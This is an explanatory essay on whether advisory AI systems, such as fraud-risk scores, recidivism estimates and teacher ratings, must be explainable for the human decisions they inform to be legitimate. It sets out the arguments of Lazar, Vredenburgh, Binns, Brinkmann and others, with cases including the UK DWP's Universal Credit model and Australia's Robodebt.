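# Must AI that advises human decision-makers be explainable to be legitimate?

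## The claim and the terms it uses

Advisory AI systems give a score, ranking, forecast or recommendation to a person who then makes a decision about somebody else. A judge may see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend before deciding on bail. Recruiters get ranked lists of applicants, doctors get suggested diagnoses, and benefits offices get lists of claims that look suspicious. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote. Often nobody involved can tell why such a program gave a particular answer.

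Philosophers, lawyers and officials disagree about whether relying on AI advice that nobody can explain is a moral problem. Some hold that a person with power over others may not rightfully rely on such advice. Others reply that reliable advice is enough, that the decision-maker only has to defend the decision on its merits, or that the human's own reasons are the ones that count. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, writes that the legitimacy of certain decisions may depend as much on a transparent process as on the decision itself.

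According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a review by the Washington think tank Brookings, 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before. The agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact", meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. The previous administration's equivalent category covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The change matters for advisory systems because a score can heavily influence an official's decision without being its principal basis. Agencies removed 32 uses from the flagged category between 2024 and 2025, in more than half of those cases because, they said, the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

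### A benefits officer and a fraud-risk score

In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer opens a claim for emergency support. The screen shows a fraud-risk score of 87 out of 100, and the agency treats any score above 70 as high risk. A private company built the scoring model and trained it on claims the agency had found fraudulent in earlier years. The officer reads the file, notices that a tenancy agreement is missing, hesitates, looks at the score again and refuses the claim. The letter to the claimant mentions the tenancy agreement but not the score.

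Something close to this happens in Britain. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process. The model scores each request for the probability of fraud or error. Requests above a threshold go to a caseworker, who reviews the information and approves or rejects the request. The department withholds payment until the caseworker has responded. In December 2025 the department told a parliamentary committee that over three years its staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high risk.

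Unlike the invented officer, the real caseworker cannot tell whether the model picked the request. To guard against human bias, the department removes the score before the caseworker sees the file and mixes in control cases.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was also testing a model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, in a written answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had denied using AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible, since a review by a member of staff is not a fraud investigation, but a claimant could understandably miss the difference.

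### The claim as a schema

People who say that AI advice must be explainable seldom all mean the same thing. What they have in common is roughly this:

> A decision-maker who has power over others uses an advisory AI system legitimately only if an explanation of *some object* is available to *some audience*.

The object of the explanation might be one output of the system, the final decision, or the whole decision system. The audience might be the decision-maker, the decision subject (the person about whom the decision is made) or the public. "Only if" makes explanation a necessary condition, but in other versions of the claim it might be sufficient, or one factor among several. "Legitimately" can refer to a moral property or to what people believe. Three objects, three audiences, three roles for explanation and two senses of legitimacy give 54 versions of the claim. Many of them are silly,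 but an argument that supports one version may not support another, and much of the disagreement comes from people defending one version and attacking a different one.

### Explanation, justification and opacity

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines explaining as communicating information that enables some presumed audience to reach a justified understanding of a thing. An explanation of AI advice is therefore information that lets a given audience reach a justified understanding of how and why an output or decision came about. The word "justified" rules out the mere feeling of having understood. The definition has to include an audience because an account that satisfies a statistician may mean nothing to a claimant, and because people want explanations for different purposes. A claimant who plans to reapply needs to know what to change, while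 an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know how scores differ between groups.

A justification, unlike an explanation, gives reasons why a decision is acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. Suppose the agency's lawyer discovers a month later that the claimant's savings were above the legal limit all along. The savings justify the refusal but don't explain it, because nobody knew about them when the officer refused. The officer's nervousness at seeing a high number may explain the refusal without justifying it. Lazar calls an account that both explains and justifies a decision a "justifying explanation".

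Explainability is the ability of a system, or of the people who run it, to give an adequate explanation when asked. An agency can be explainable without attaching an explanation to every letter it sends. Opacity is the lack of explainability, and Lazar traces it to three sources.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. The company that owns COMPAS, a tool that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States, keeps its algorithm secret as intellectual property. Public bodies also withhold information. The UK Department for Work and Pensions analysed the fairness of its advances model in early 2024 but did not publish the results, saying that doing so would make the model less effective at controlling fraud.

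Complexity means that a system has too many parts. The 87 on the officer's screen depends on data from several databases, the company's model, the agency's threshold and the software that displays the result. Even if someone understands each part, quite possibly no one understands how they work together.

Inscrutability is a property of the learned model itself. An inscrutable model can weigh a vast number of relations among variables, and those relations need not be smooth or run in one direction. For example, the model's score might rise with the number of past addresses, then fall, then jump at a value that no person chose.

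Other writers classify the sources of opacity a little differently. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, names complexity and proprietary secrecy. Sales lists deliberate concealment, computer illiteracy and intrinsic difficulty. Illiteracy is a useful addition because it lies in the audience. Code that any programmer can follow is opaque to a tribunal whose members cannot read code.

Secrecy and inscrutability call for different remedies. A legislature can end secrecy by ordering publication, but publication does not make an inscrutable model understandable. Even if the company gave the officer every number inside its model, the officer would know no more about the 87 than before.

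### What is explained, and to whom

If the object of explanation is the model's output, someone must be able to say why the model gave this claimant a score of 87, perhaps because the claimant had changed address three times in a year and had just opened a bank account. That explanation leaves out the officer's part in the decision. If the object is the final decision, someone must be able to say why the officer refused the claim. The letter doesn't explain this, because it cites the tenancy agreement and omits the score, which was decisive. A fuller letter could disclose the score and still not explain why the model produced it.

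If the object to be explained is the whole decision system, the agency has to account for the rules it applies, the data the model learned from, the choice of 70 as the threshold and the instructions officers receive about high scores. An agency could do all of this well and still not know why a particular claimant scored 87. For Lazar that would often be good enough, because he is mainly concerned with decision systems and holds that legitimacy does not require detailed technical explanations of inscrutable models. Where explaining each output is not feasible, Abiri likewise accepts published principles for the whole system, short letters of reasons for weighty decisions and a predictable way to ask for a second look. Both writers treat opacity as a threat to legitimacy, but neither requires that every output be traced through the model, so the objection that such tracing is impossible does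 not apply to their positions.

Even "the decision" can mean either the choice to refer a claim or the caseworker's decision on payment. When the DWP's model refers a claim, the claimant must find and send more evidence, and the National Audit Office puts the median delay to payment at one day. The department's assessment for 2024-25 found that the model over-referred older claimants and people who were not UK nationals. If the caseworker then pays a claimant in full, there is no refusal to ask about, but the model's score still triggered a decision to single that person out.

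The choice of audience changes the claim just as much. The officer wants to know how far to trust the 87. On learning that it rests largely on changes of address, and seeing in the file that the claimant had fled a violent partner, the officer could sensibly discount it. The claimant wants grounds for an appeal. Members of the public, most of whom will never meet either of them, want to know whether the agency is applying rules it is entitled to apply. An explanation can reach one of these audiences and miss the others. In June 2025 the DWP shared its 2024 fairness results with members of the Public Accounts Committee in a private briefing, which informed some of the public's representatives and no claimants. (It published a newer assessment the following month.)

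The DWP hides the score from caseworkers to keep their judgment independent. Anyone who thinks the decision-maker must always have an explanation of the system's output has to count this as a defect, but someone who thinks the explanation is for the claimant or the public can approve of it, provided those people can get one elsewhere.

### How strong the link is

On the necessary-condition version, the officer should not use the score without the required explanation, however accurate the score is. The sufficient-condition version is implausible. An agency could explain openly and fully that it adds twenty points for a foreign surname, and that would not make its refusals legitimate. The factor version is the most flexible. It counts explanation in favour of legitimacy alongside such things as accuracy, a working appeals process and the officer's independent reading of the file, and strength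 in one may make up for weakness in another. Whether the officer did wrong by using an unexplained score then depends on these other factors.

Lazar defends a necessary condition for legitimate high-stakes power over people, with two qualifications that his critics could easily overlook. First, he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an agency can be more or less legitimate. Second, he allows that a sufficiently valuable goal may make it permissible to use power illegitimately, though the objection to doing so remains. Calling an agency's use of a model illegitimate is therefore a serious complaint, but it does not always mean that the agency must stop using the model.

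The strength of the link may also depend on how much the system actually decides. In augmentation, the AI's output informs a person who still exercises judgment over the decision, as when the officer weighs the score of 87 against the file and is prepared to go against it. In replacement, the AI's output settles the decision, whether or not a person formally signs it, as when officers refuse every claim above 70 and add their names. A signature is poor evidence of which one is happening in a real office, and telling them apart requires separate tests.

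### Legitimacy, authority and substantive justification

Lazar asks three separate questions about power, which he labels "what", "how" and "who". Substantive justification concerns what the decision-maker uses power for, such as whether preventing fraud is a good aim and whether refusing this claim serves it. Legitimacy concerns how the decision-maker uses power. He thinks it requires the powerful to stay within limits, follow clear rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, let people see the evidence against them and answer it, and face real challenge when they fail. Authority concerns who may use the power.

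The benefits officer's decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the claimant really was committing fraud, the refusal was right in substance, but it may still have been illegitimate because the claimant never learned of the score and could not respond to it. Or suppose the officer followed every procedure, but the company's engineers had set the threshold at 70 because it made the product look effective in a sales demonstration. The engineers' choice then helps decide who gets paid, although the law gave power over claims only to the officer. Explaining the 87 to the claimant would not fix this problem of authority, though an explanation of the whole system might reveal it.

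Legitimacy in this moral sense is different from perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision or institution is rightful. Abiri uses the word in the second sense, following a sociological tradition that goes back to Max Weber, and argues that opaque systems lose legitimacy because the people subject to them cannot come to believe that the power over them is rightful. Surveys and experiments can test claims about what people believe, but they cannot settle whether a decision is morally legitimate. If the agency sent the claimant a warm, fluent letter giving reasons that had played no part in the refusal, the claimant might well believe, mistakenly, that the process was fair. An honest account of the score might equally leave the claimant furious with an agency that had treated the claim properly.

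## Philosophical argument for the claim: the public must be able to check power

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, derives the duty to explain AI from a general view about power. On that view, an opaque fraud score is objectionable because citizens cannot tell whether the people who built it and the people who use it are staying within the limits of their power. His argument has four premises:

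1. People use AI systems to govern others, often where a great deal is at stake.
2. Unless some extremely valuable goal requires an exception, governing power is morally acceptable only if its holders use it legitimately and have proper authority to hold it.
3. Power meets those two standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can tell that it does. This is the publicity requirement.
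4. They can tell only if the powerful are able to explain how decisions came about and who made them.

It follows that anyone who governs with the help of AI must be able to explain their decisions to the community.

### From power to publicity

Lazar defines power as one-way control, in which A can shape B's prospects, options or attitudes and B cannot do the same to A. To govern is to settle, apply and enforce the norms by which an institution runs. Software adds to power partly by concentrating it. For instance, the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of American jurisdictions by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. In the benefits office described earlier, an officer with harsh views harms only the claimants whose cases that officer handles, while a vendor who lowers the high-risk threshold from 70 to 65 affects every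 office that uses the product.

Lazar thinks power always needs defending, even when it isn't bad, because it conflicts on its face with three democratic values. If A has power over B, B runs a risk of wrongful interference, which threatens B's liberty. A and B also stand in a hierarchy, which threatens their equality. And a society in which A has power over everyone else is not governing itself. A good enough end can outweigh these objections only if no less objectionable means would achieve it, so it is better to remove the objections by putting limits on A. If A has to follow standards that everyone else has set, they have some power over A too. And if A holds office only because the others authorised A through a democratic process, they are still governing themselves.

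The publicity requirement is the most contentious premise. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens could never find out whether officials follow the rules or who appointed them. He thinks it is almost true by definition that such a state isn't legitimate. One reason is that people cannot hold officials to limits if they cannot see when officials break them. Another is that how people understand their social relations is part of what those relations are, so people who cannot tell whether the powerful treat them as equals do not really have equal standing.

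The practical reason seems the more secure of the two. An employee whose firm keeps salaries secret may still earn the same as her colleagues. Having no assurance of equal treatment is a real loss, but it is not the same as being treated unequally.

Lazar also compares authorising a government with giving consent, since both make it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong. Consent is doubtful when the person giving it doesn't know what they are agreeing to. It also has to be public, because other people act on it. Suppose a car owner lends the car to a friend and goes abroad. A neighbour who sees the friend driving away has good reason to intervene, unless the owner has told the neighbour about the loan or the friend can show the keys. People can also withdraw consent, but only if they know it is in force. Lazar thinks all of this applies to political authorisation too.

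Unlike ordinary consent, authorisation can also give officials the standing to issue orders. Lazar gives the example of a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a constable who cannot prove the appointment orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. According to Lazar, you have no reason to obey, and the town has tried and failed to confer authority.

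The example supports less than it seems to. A public register of appointments would fix the problem completely, even if nobody in the town understood how the computer made its random choice. One could also reject Lazar's verdict and say that the constable does have authority but can't prove it. The order would then bind you, even though you would have no reason to believe that it does.

Because the argument is about authorisation, Lazar holds that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected by the decision. If the agency used an illegitimate process to refuse a claimant who was committing fraud, the claimant may have little to complain about, but everyone else has a complaint because the agency acted in their name and ignored the limits they had set. The agency must therefore be able to explain its decisions when the community or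 its representatives ask. A reasonably competent citizen who makes some effort must be able to understand the explanation, but it need not be tailored to each person's abilities.

### What officials must be able to explain

Lazar works out what the community would need to know in order to check each part of legitimacy and authority:

- Which rules the system applied, and whether anyone changed them to suit the software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, chased welfare debts using a rule that it had no business applying.
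- What data the model learned from, and whether those data are proper evidence for the decision. Lazar suggests that a person's browsing history should not affect their creditworthiness.
- Whether like cases get like treatment. One test is to change a feature that should make no difference, such as race, and see whether the output changes. Lazar admits that the test has limits, partly because models are good at inferring race from other data.
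- Whether the result is robust. A trivial change in the input might have reversed it. Or the engineers might have chosen arbitrarily among several models that performed about equally well overall but would have treated particular people very differently.
- What each person who designed and used the system contributed to the outcome.
- Who authorised the decision-maker, who authorised *them*, and so on back to the electorate. Contractors who turn a statute into code are a weak link, since they have no authority to adapt the law.

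None of this involves tracing how a model computes a score, so Lazar's argument does not require technical explanations. An agency can answer the questions about rules, data, responsibility and authorisation from its manuals, contracts and records. Testing whether the model is robust and treats like cases alike means running it on altered cases, which takes access to the model but not an understanding of its internal workings.

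Lazar still thinks inscrutability is a drawback. He imagines a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right would be more self-determining. Lazar thinks a community that relies on models even scientists don't understand is likewise less self-determining than it would be if it understood them. Where possible, he wants developers to build models that show how much each feature contributed to a decision. He also wants to know whether a system relies on mere correlation when the decision depends on causation, as when an official must judge whether something is a person's own fault. Records cannot show this, and testing a model from the outside gives only partial evidence. So on Lazar's view, an agency with an inscrutable model can meet the publicity requirement and still be somewhat worse off than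 one whose model people can understand.

### Public reason

Public reason is the idea that laws and institutions must be justifiable from some common point of view to everyone who lives under them, even though those people disagree deeply. Officials may therefore base their decisions on principles and facts that all reasonable people could accept, but not on a controversial doctrine, even if it is true.

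Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies this idea to disputes that continue after a decision-maker has given an explanation. Suppose a bank's automated system refuses someone a loan, and the bank explains how the system works and why it thinks the system is suitable. The applicant understands the explanation but doesn't accept that statistical patterns in other people's behaviour are a fair basis for lending. If the bank's standards settle the dispute, the explanation is a formality, but if the applicant's standards do, anyone with unusual enough views can block even an accurate and responsible system. Binns argues that the bank must justify its system in terms that all reasonable people could accept, and that the applicant's complaint must meet the same test. For example, an applicant who used to benefit from religious favouritism in housing has no valid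 complaint when a fairer system removes that advantage.

Binns allows that opacity sometimes undermines a justification. If a decision-maker can say only that a neural network produced the result, we may conclude that the justification fails by default. In other cases, a system's purpose matters more than its workings. For example, it may be more important to know whether a search engine favours popular, authentic or novel results than to know exactly how it finds them.

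Lazar suggests that officials' reasons should perhaps be ones nobody could reasonably reject, but he thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on record so that people can object to them. Suppose the benefits agency publishes a rule that adds points to a claimant's score for living in a poor district. Citizens can then judge the rule, and they may well find it unacceptable. The rule still fails Binns's standard even though it is public.

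Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, combine the two concerns. They argue that institutions must justify their choices to someone with real powers of oversight, and that explanations are valuable insofar as they make this possible. Like Lazar, they see accountability as both part of democratic self-government and a way to get better decisions. They point out that a king who fears a rebellion may behave well but isn't accountable, because he owes his subjects no account of what he does. They think a technical explanation of a model can even distract people, since it describes the rules but not why an institution chose them.

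Abiri calls opacity a "legitimacy defect", meaning a defect in perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Abiri's argument can support Lazar's conclusion only if people's beliefs about power partly determine whether that power is rightful.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a standard closer to public reason to grade systems of AI governance as strong, adequate, strained or failing. A system with proprietary decision criteria and inaccessible justifications is graded "strained". The "failing" grade is for quasi-governmental power without democratic authorisation, so opacity is a serious fault but not the worst one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) is stricter. It ties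 political legitimacy to informed consent, requires the rules of the game to be evident to everyone, and concludes that AI decision tools could not offer anything similar. However, it is discussing whether AI summaries of what people want could replace voting, which is a much more extreme case than an official consulting a score.

### Can ordinary people know whether power is legitimate?

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that legitimacy need not be knowable to ordinary observers. He calls a value transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether a given thing has it. He accepts that a lack of transparency can be troubling, as in his opening example of Anthony, whose country conscripts him to fight in a war that is just for reasons only its top politicians and diplomats know. Brinkmann still thinks that our best theories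 of legitimacy are probably not transparent, and he gives two arguments.

The direct argument is that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and ordinary people sometimes cannot recognise extreme injustice, so they sometimes cannot recognise illegitimacy. Brinkmann illustrates hidden injustice with the example of Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at a classist and racist elite college. Smith's tutors are harder on him than on others and give him less help. His classmates denigrate him, his work suffers and he drops out. The dean sees only tough teaching, banter and a student who wasn't good enough, and Smith himself may come to agree. The college has treated him unjustly, but quite possibly nobody there is in a position to know it. Brinkmann adds that in past societies built on slavery or colonial exploitation, some people of normal intelligence could not see what was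 wrong with their society.

The indirect argument starts from the fact that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise existing power, as radical feminists do when they object to patriarchy. But what people can know depends partly on their society. If power could be illegitimate only when the people under it could find that out, a society that misled its members thoroughly enough could not be criticised in this way.

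Brinkmann targets the publicity requirement in Lazar's argument. Lazar says that legitimate power must be recognisable, while the direct argument shows only that *illegitimate* power can go unrecognised. Both could be true, but people under fair institutions may then struggle to recognise them as fair. If a racist college can look, from the inside, just like a demanding one, then students at a college that is merely demanding may be unable to rule out that theirs is racist. By Lazar's standard, their college would lack legitimacy through no fault of its own, and so would many governments.

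In Brinkmann's more direct counterexample, a feminist government that was dismantling patriarchy could have authority over sexists who are unable to see that it does. Lazar could answer that only reasonably competent citizens need to be able to tell. But Brinkmann argues that restricting the audience to "reasonable" people begs the question if the word means people with the right political views, and that in the everyday sense the dean and the tutors are reasonable people who notice nothing. Lazar's "competent" seems to refer to ability and effort rather than to political views, so he needs to answer the example of the dean.

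Lazar's best reply is that Brinkmann means something broader by "legitimacy". For Brinkmann, power must at least be permissible to be legitimate, so any extreme injustice can make it illegitimate. Lazar treats whether power serves just ends as a separate question and asks the public to check narrower things, many of which are documented. A dean who fails to recognize racism can still find out whether an agency published its rules and who signed the contract for its software.

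This reply has a gap, because Lazar's list also includes treating like cases alike, which the college failed to do. But unfair treatment that no participant notices can show up in statistics. A caseworker at the Department for Work and Pensions could hardly have noticed that the advances model over-referred older claimants, but the department's own assessment found it. Brinkmann himself says that detecting some injustices may take serious statistical work, which is a good reason to make agencies do that work and publish the results.

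Even so, Lazar probably has to accept a weaker requirement, that the public must be able to check whatever can be checked. He can accept it because he thinks legitimacy comes in degrees. But the change turns a strict constraint into an aim to balance against other aims, as Brinkmann says of a similar change. Where nobody can know the facts, explanation is then one factor in legitimacy rather than a necessary condition. Brinkmann's argument does not excuse an agency that has the facts and withholds them.

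### Medical AI and institutional review

In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure used public reason to defend a much stricter rule than Lazar's. Maclure argued that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Human reasoning is often opaque too, but in Maclure's view courts and review bodies compensate by deliberating openly, and opaque AI has no equivalent.

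Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the rule fails on either of two readings. It might mean that doctors and regulators must know how an AI tool reaches its outputs. Medicine has never met that standard. Doctors prescribed lithium and aspirin for years without knowing precisely how they worked, and few people would have wanted them banned. Trial evidence, safety and efficacy reviews, professional guidelines and negligence law justified their use. Da Silva says that the same institutions, with stricter standards of evidence and regular audits, can justify using an opaque AI tool.

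The rule might instead require only that someone give good public reasons for permitting the tool. Da Silva accepts this version but points out that an opaque tool can meet it. He imagines one that performs well in varied populations, keeps performing well on new data and stays within agreed limits for a long time. Then an analysis of which inputs drive its recommendations produces a bizarre result. Da Silva would investigate further but leave the tool on the market. He limits this claim to tools that have passed rigorous testing and is most confident about lower-risk ones.

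This is a strong objection to Maclure but a fairly weak one to Lazar, who doesn't require anyone to know how a model turns inputs into outputs. The reviews Da Silva relies on also need a good deal of explanation in Lazar's sense, since regulators have to see the test results, and Da Silva welcomes a proposal that developers document and defend their design choices. It is harder to say whether the comparison with medicine carries over to other fields. Lazar points out that doctors usually want what their patients want and that trials can measure whether a treatment works. A benefits agency under pressure to cut fraud has interests that conflict with a claimant's, and there may be no equivalent of a medicines regulator to check its model.

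### Secrecy, and systems that do not govern

Some systems work only if people don't know how they work. If fraudsters knew what raised their scores, they would change their behaviour. Lazar concedes that this need for secrecy can sometimes override the demand for explanation, but he thinks it mostly counts against explaining decisions to the people subject to them. The community can get its explanation through representatives. Nobody expects an army to explain its AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, he says, but it should explain them, in a secure setting, to the elected representatives of the people it protects. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, similarly concludes that, for the present, full transparency is feasible only for oversight bodies.

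The private briefing that the Department for Work and Pensions gave to members of the Public Accounts Committee fits this model. It also shows how little the model lets citizens check for themselves. A citizen who hears about such a briefing knows only that some members of parliament have seen the figures, and can't tell from that whether the department uses its power legitimately. To be reassured, the citizen needs to know what the members concluded and whether they had the expertise and power to act on it. Gillis and Simons likewise insist that regulators need information, resources and powers.

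Another objection is that most AI systems don't govern anybody. Lazar replies that this would make his argument less important, but not wrong, because the argument is only about what follows *if* people use AI to govern. He also thinks people plainly do use it that way. Governments use it in welfare and criminal justice, and technology companies use it to enforce copyright law on their platforms, where fear of liability leads them to remove too much. He doesn't accept that users consent to this by agreeing to terms and conditions, because consent counts for little when the only alternative is to leave the digital world, and because one person's agreement to share data also exposes people who never agreed.

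This reply leaves some advisory systems outside the argument. A judge who sees a risk estimate and a benefits officer who sees a fraud score both exercise state power. A small firm that ranks applicants for a single job has power over them but hardly governs them. The case changes if hundreds of employers buy the same ranking software, because its maker then influences who can find work in an entire trade. A doctor's use of a diagnostic tool is even less like governing than the small firm's ranking, at least where the patient can refuse treatment or see another doctor. The public's right to check those who govern it is not an obvious reason to explain a diagnosis to a patient, though there may be others.

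### Systems that only advise

Lazar applies the argument even to systems that only advise, where it might seem to lose its force because the official still holds the power and the public can question the official. He demands an account of the rules whenever computers *support* significant decisions, and COMPAS, one of his main examples, informs judges without replacing them.

A simple calculation shows why he may be right. Suppose the score changes a benefits officer's decision in one claim out of twenty. An officer could honestly say that the score rarely matters. But if the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, the score changes 5,000 outcomes, and whoever chose the data and the threshold has power over those claimants. Reviewing officers' reasons one file at a time would probably not reveal this power, particularly if, as in the invented case, the letters never mention the score.

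Less influence does mean less power, and Lazar's standards become more permissive as the stakes fall. A score that changed five decisions a year would therefore call for much less explanation than one that changed 5,000. If officers would decide every claim the same way without the score, the public would have nothing to check except the agency's reason for paying for it.

An agency that uses a model's advice must also be able to explain how much difference the advice makes. It could find out by recording how often officers depart from the score, or by hiding the score in a random sample of claims and comparing the results. Without some such measurement, it cannot tell the public whether its officers or its vendor decides who gets paid, no matter how well it understands the model.

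## Philosophical argument for the claim: people must be able to answer decisions about them

Under Lazar's argument, an agency could give its explanation to a closed committee while the claimant learns nothing. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead with the person affected by the decision. She argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions because they need them to look after their own interests.

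One of her main examples is IMPACT, an advisory system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate schoolteachers. The city used the ratings as an input to decisions about whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

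### A right that protects an interest

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. To show that a particular right exists, one has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. The burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement, including the officials who would have to write the explanations.

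The argument rests on an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests to decision-makers and to act on the rules they apply to you. Someone who knows the rules for getting a job, a loan or a benefit can take steps to qualify, sometimes over years. Self-advocacy also requires being able to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning ahead depends on this accountability, since it makes little sense to train for three years if a clerical error can get your application rejected and nobody will fix it. Vredenburgh also includes having a say in what the rules are, as when citizens comment on a draft regulation.

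Vredenburgh thinks this interest is especially important in hierarchies that people can't reasonably avoid. People at the top can give orders, set standards and impose penalties. Knowledge is scattered through the organisation, so outsiders struggle to find out which rule affected them, and the people who write the rules know little about the lives of those who must follow them. Some of these institutions use coercion, and others control goods that people need on fair terms, such as credit. She argues that an institution you can't opt out of has legitimate power over you only if you can adapt to its rules and get its mistakes corrected. Punishment is the most familiar case. Most people think a state may not punish someone who had no opportunity to obey the law.

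This argument applies to some private employers and lenders that don't govern anyone in Lazar's sense. It doesn't apply to all of them equally, and Vredenburgh leaves open exactly how much fairness requires in the labour market.

### What the claimant could do with an explanation

Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. A rule-based causal explanation gives the relevant rules and what people generally have to do to get a good result under them. A lender, for instance, would say what makes borrowers likely to repay and which of those things its rules favour, but would not have to trace how its model reached a particular score. A rule-based normative explanation gives the rules and the main reasons for thinking that they, or their application in this case, are appropriate. This second kind is partly a justification, but it has to cite the rules the institution actually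 uses.

The causal explanation would help the benefits claimant with paperwork. If the claimant learned that the agency needs proof of address to check a claim for housing costs, they could send the tenancy agreement next time. The explanation would help much less with the fraud score of 87, because claimants who are already honest can't lower their scores by becoming honest, and someone who moved three times to escape a violent partner can't undo the moves.

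The normative explanation would be more useful. Suppose the agency explains that it treats scores above 70 as high risk, that changes of address raise the score, and that it accepts this because many past fraudsters moved often. The claimant can reply that their own moves had a different cause, so the agency's reason doesn't apply. Without that reason, the claimant would have only an accurate statement about three changes of address and nothing to dispute. With only the officer's letter, a claimant might find the tenancy agreement, reapply and be refused again.

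The third part of self-advocacy is having a say in the rules. Before the agency adopted the rule, a charity for victims of domestic violence could use the same explanation to object that the rule would catch people who had fled their homes.

Vredenburgh considers the objection that people need only evidence of wrongdoing. For example, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 with employers that used personality tests, and all of them rejected him. Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Nobody explained the rejections, but that one piece of evidence was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh answers that most people in Behm's position would not have known what the evidence meant. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected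 her over her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer was using it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

### The cost of explaining

Explanations seem to be either too simple to help or too complicated to understand. An institution could tailor each one to its recipient, but that would take a lot of staff time and personal data. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and free access to experts who can help people use it.

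She supports this with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which estimated a person's income for each fortnight by spreading their yearly income evenly. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$26,000 in half a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the other half. The scheme would calculate that the fruit picker earned A$1,000 every fortnight and therefore owed money. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could contest their debts without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their own files.

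The experts would do what a good caseworker does. When Indiana automated its welfare offices, people refused for "failure to cooperate" had no caseworker to tell them which form lacked a signature. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no claimant could discover alone. For example, an adviser might meet ten refused claimants in a month who had all recently left violent homes.

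The Robodebt example makes explanation look easier than it often is, because the faulty rule was simple arithmetic. The score of 87 does not come from such a rule. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that build a simpler model to imitate the original, and she says that these explanations are possible and take few resources to produce. It also matters whether they are true. She accepts that some systems may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and says that whether these are acceptable should depend on the stakes. If an institution is handing out benefits such as jobs, a loose explanation may be enough. If it is imposing serious harms or distributing entitlements, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to comply. Emergency support is presumably an entitlement, so on her view an agency may not let an inexplicable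 score settle claims, however accurate the score is.

She also says that the right to an explanation is only one in a package of rights. People can't use an explanation to get a refusal reversed if there is no appeals process, and an appeals process is of little use to them if they can't tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

### Trust, consent and a person's own reasons

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right to an explanation on consent. They focus mainly on businesses that process customers' data. When you agree to a company's terms, you agree to what the company has told you it will do. But nobody can fully predict what a learning system will later do with the data, so any explanation in advance is incomplete. Kim and Routledge conclude that consent to such a system must involve trust. The company invites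 you to rely on it in situations neither of you can foresee, and its readiness to explain itself afterwards gives you a reason to accept.

They think two rights follow. The first lets people whom the system has harmed or wronged demand to know what happened and why. One of their examples is Jamie Hansson, whose husband got an Apple Card credit limit twenty times higher than hers in 2019, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. The second right lets people who have suffered no harm ask how the company has been using their data, so that they can decide whether to withdraw.

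Kim and Routledge admit that the right to an explanation has much less basis where consent isn't needed. A benefits agency doesn't ask claimants for permission to check for fraud, so the argument applies better to lenders and online platforms. Kim and Routledge also claim that only readiness to explain can provide the assurance that consent requires. That seems too strong, since a lender could also reassure its customers with independent audits or a promise of compensation.

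The philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen base their argument on "deliberative agency", a person's ability to form judgements and plans for their own reasons. A patient can't properly decide whether to have an operation without knowing why the doctor recommends it. Jongepier and Keymolen argue that people have a right to an explanation when the missing knowledge matters to their central beliefs or goals and some other person or institution is responsible for providing it. Unlike Lazar's argument, theirs gives even a patient who is free to see another doctor a strong claim to an explanation.

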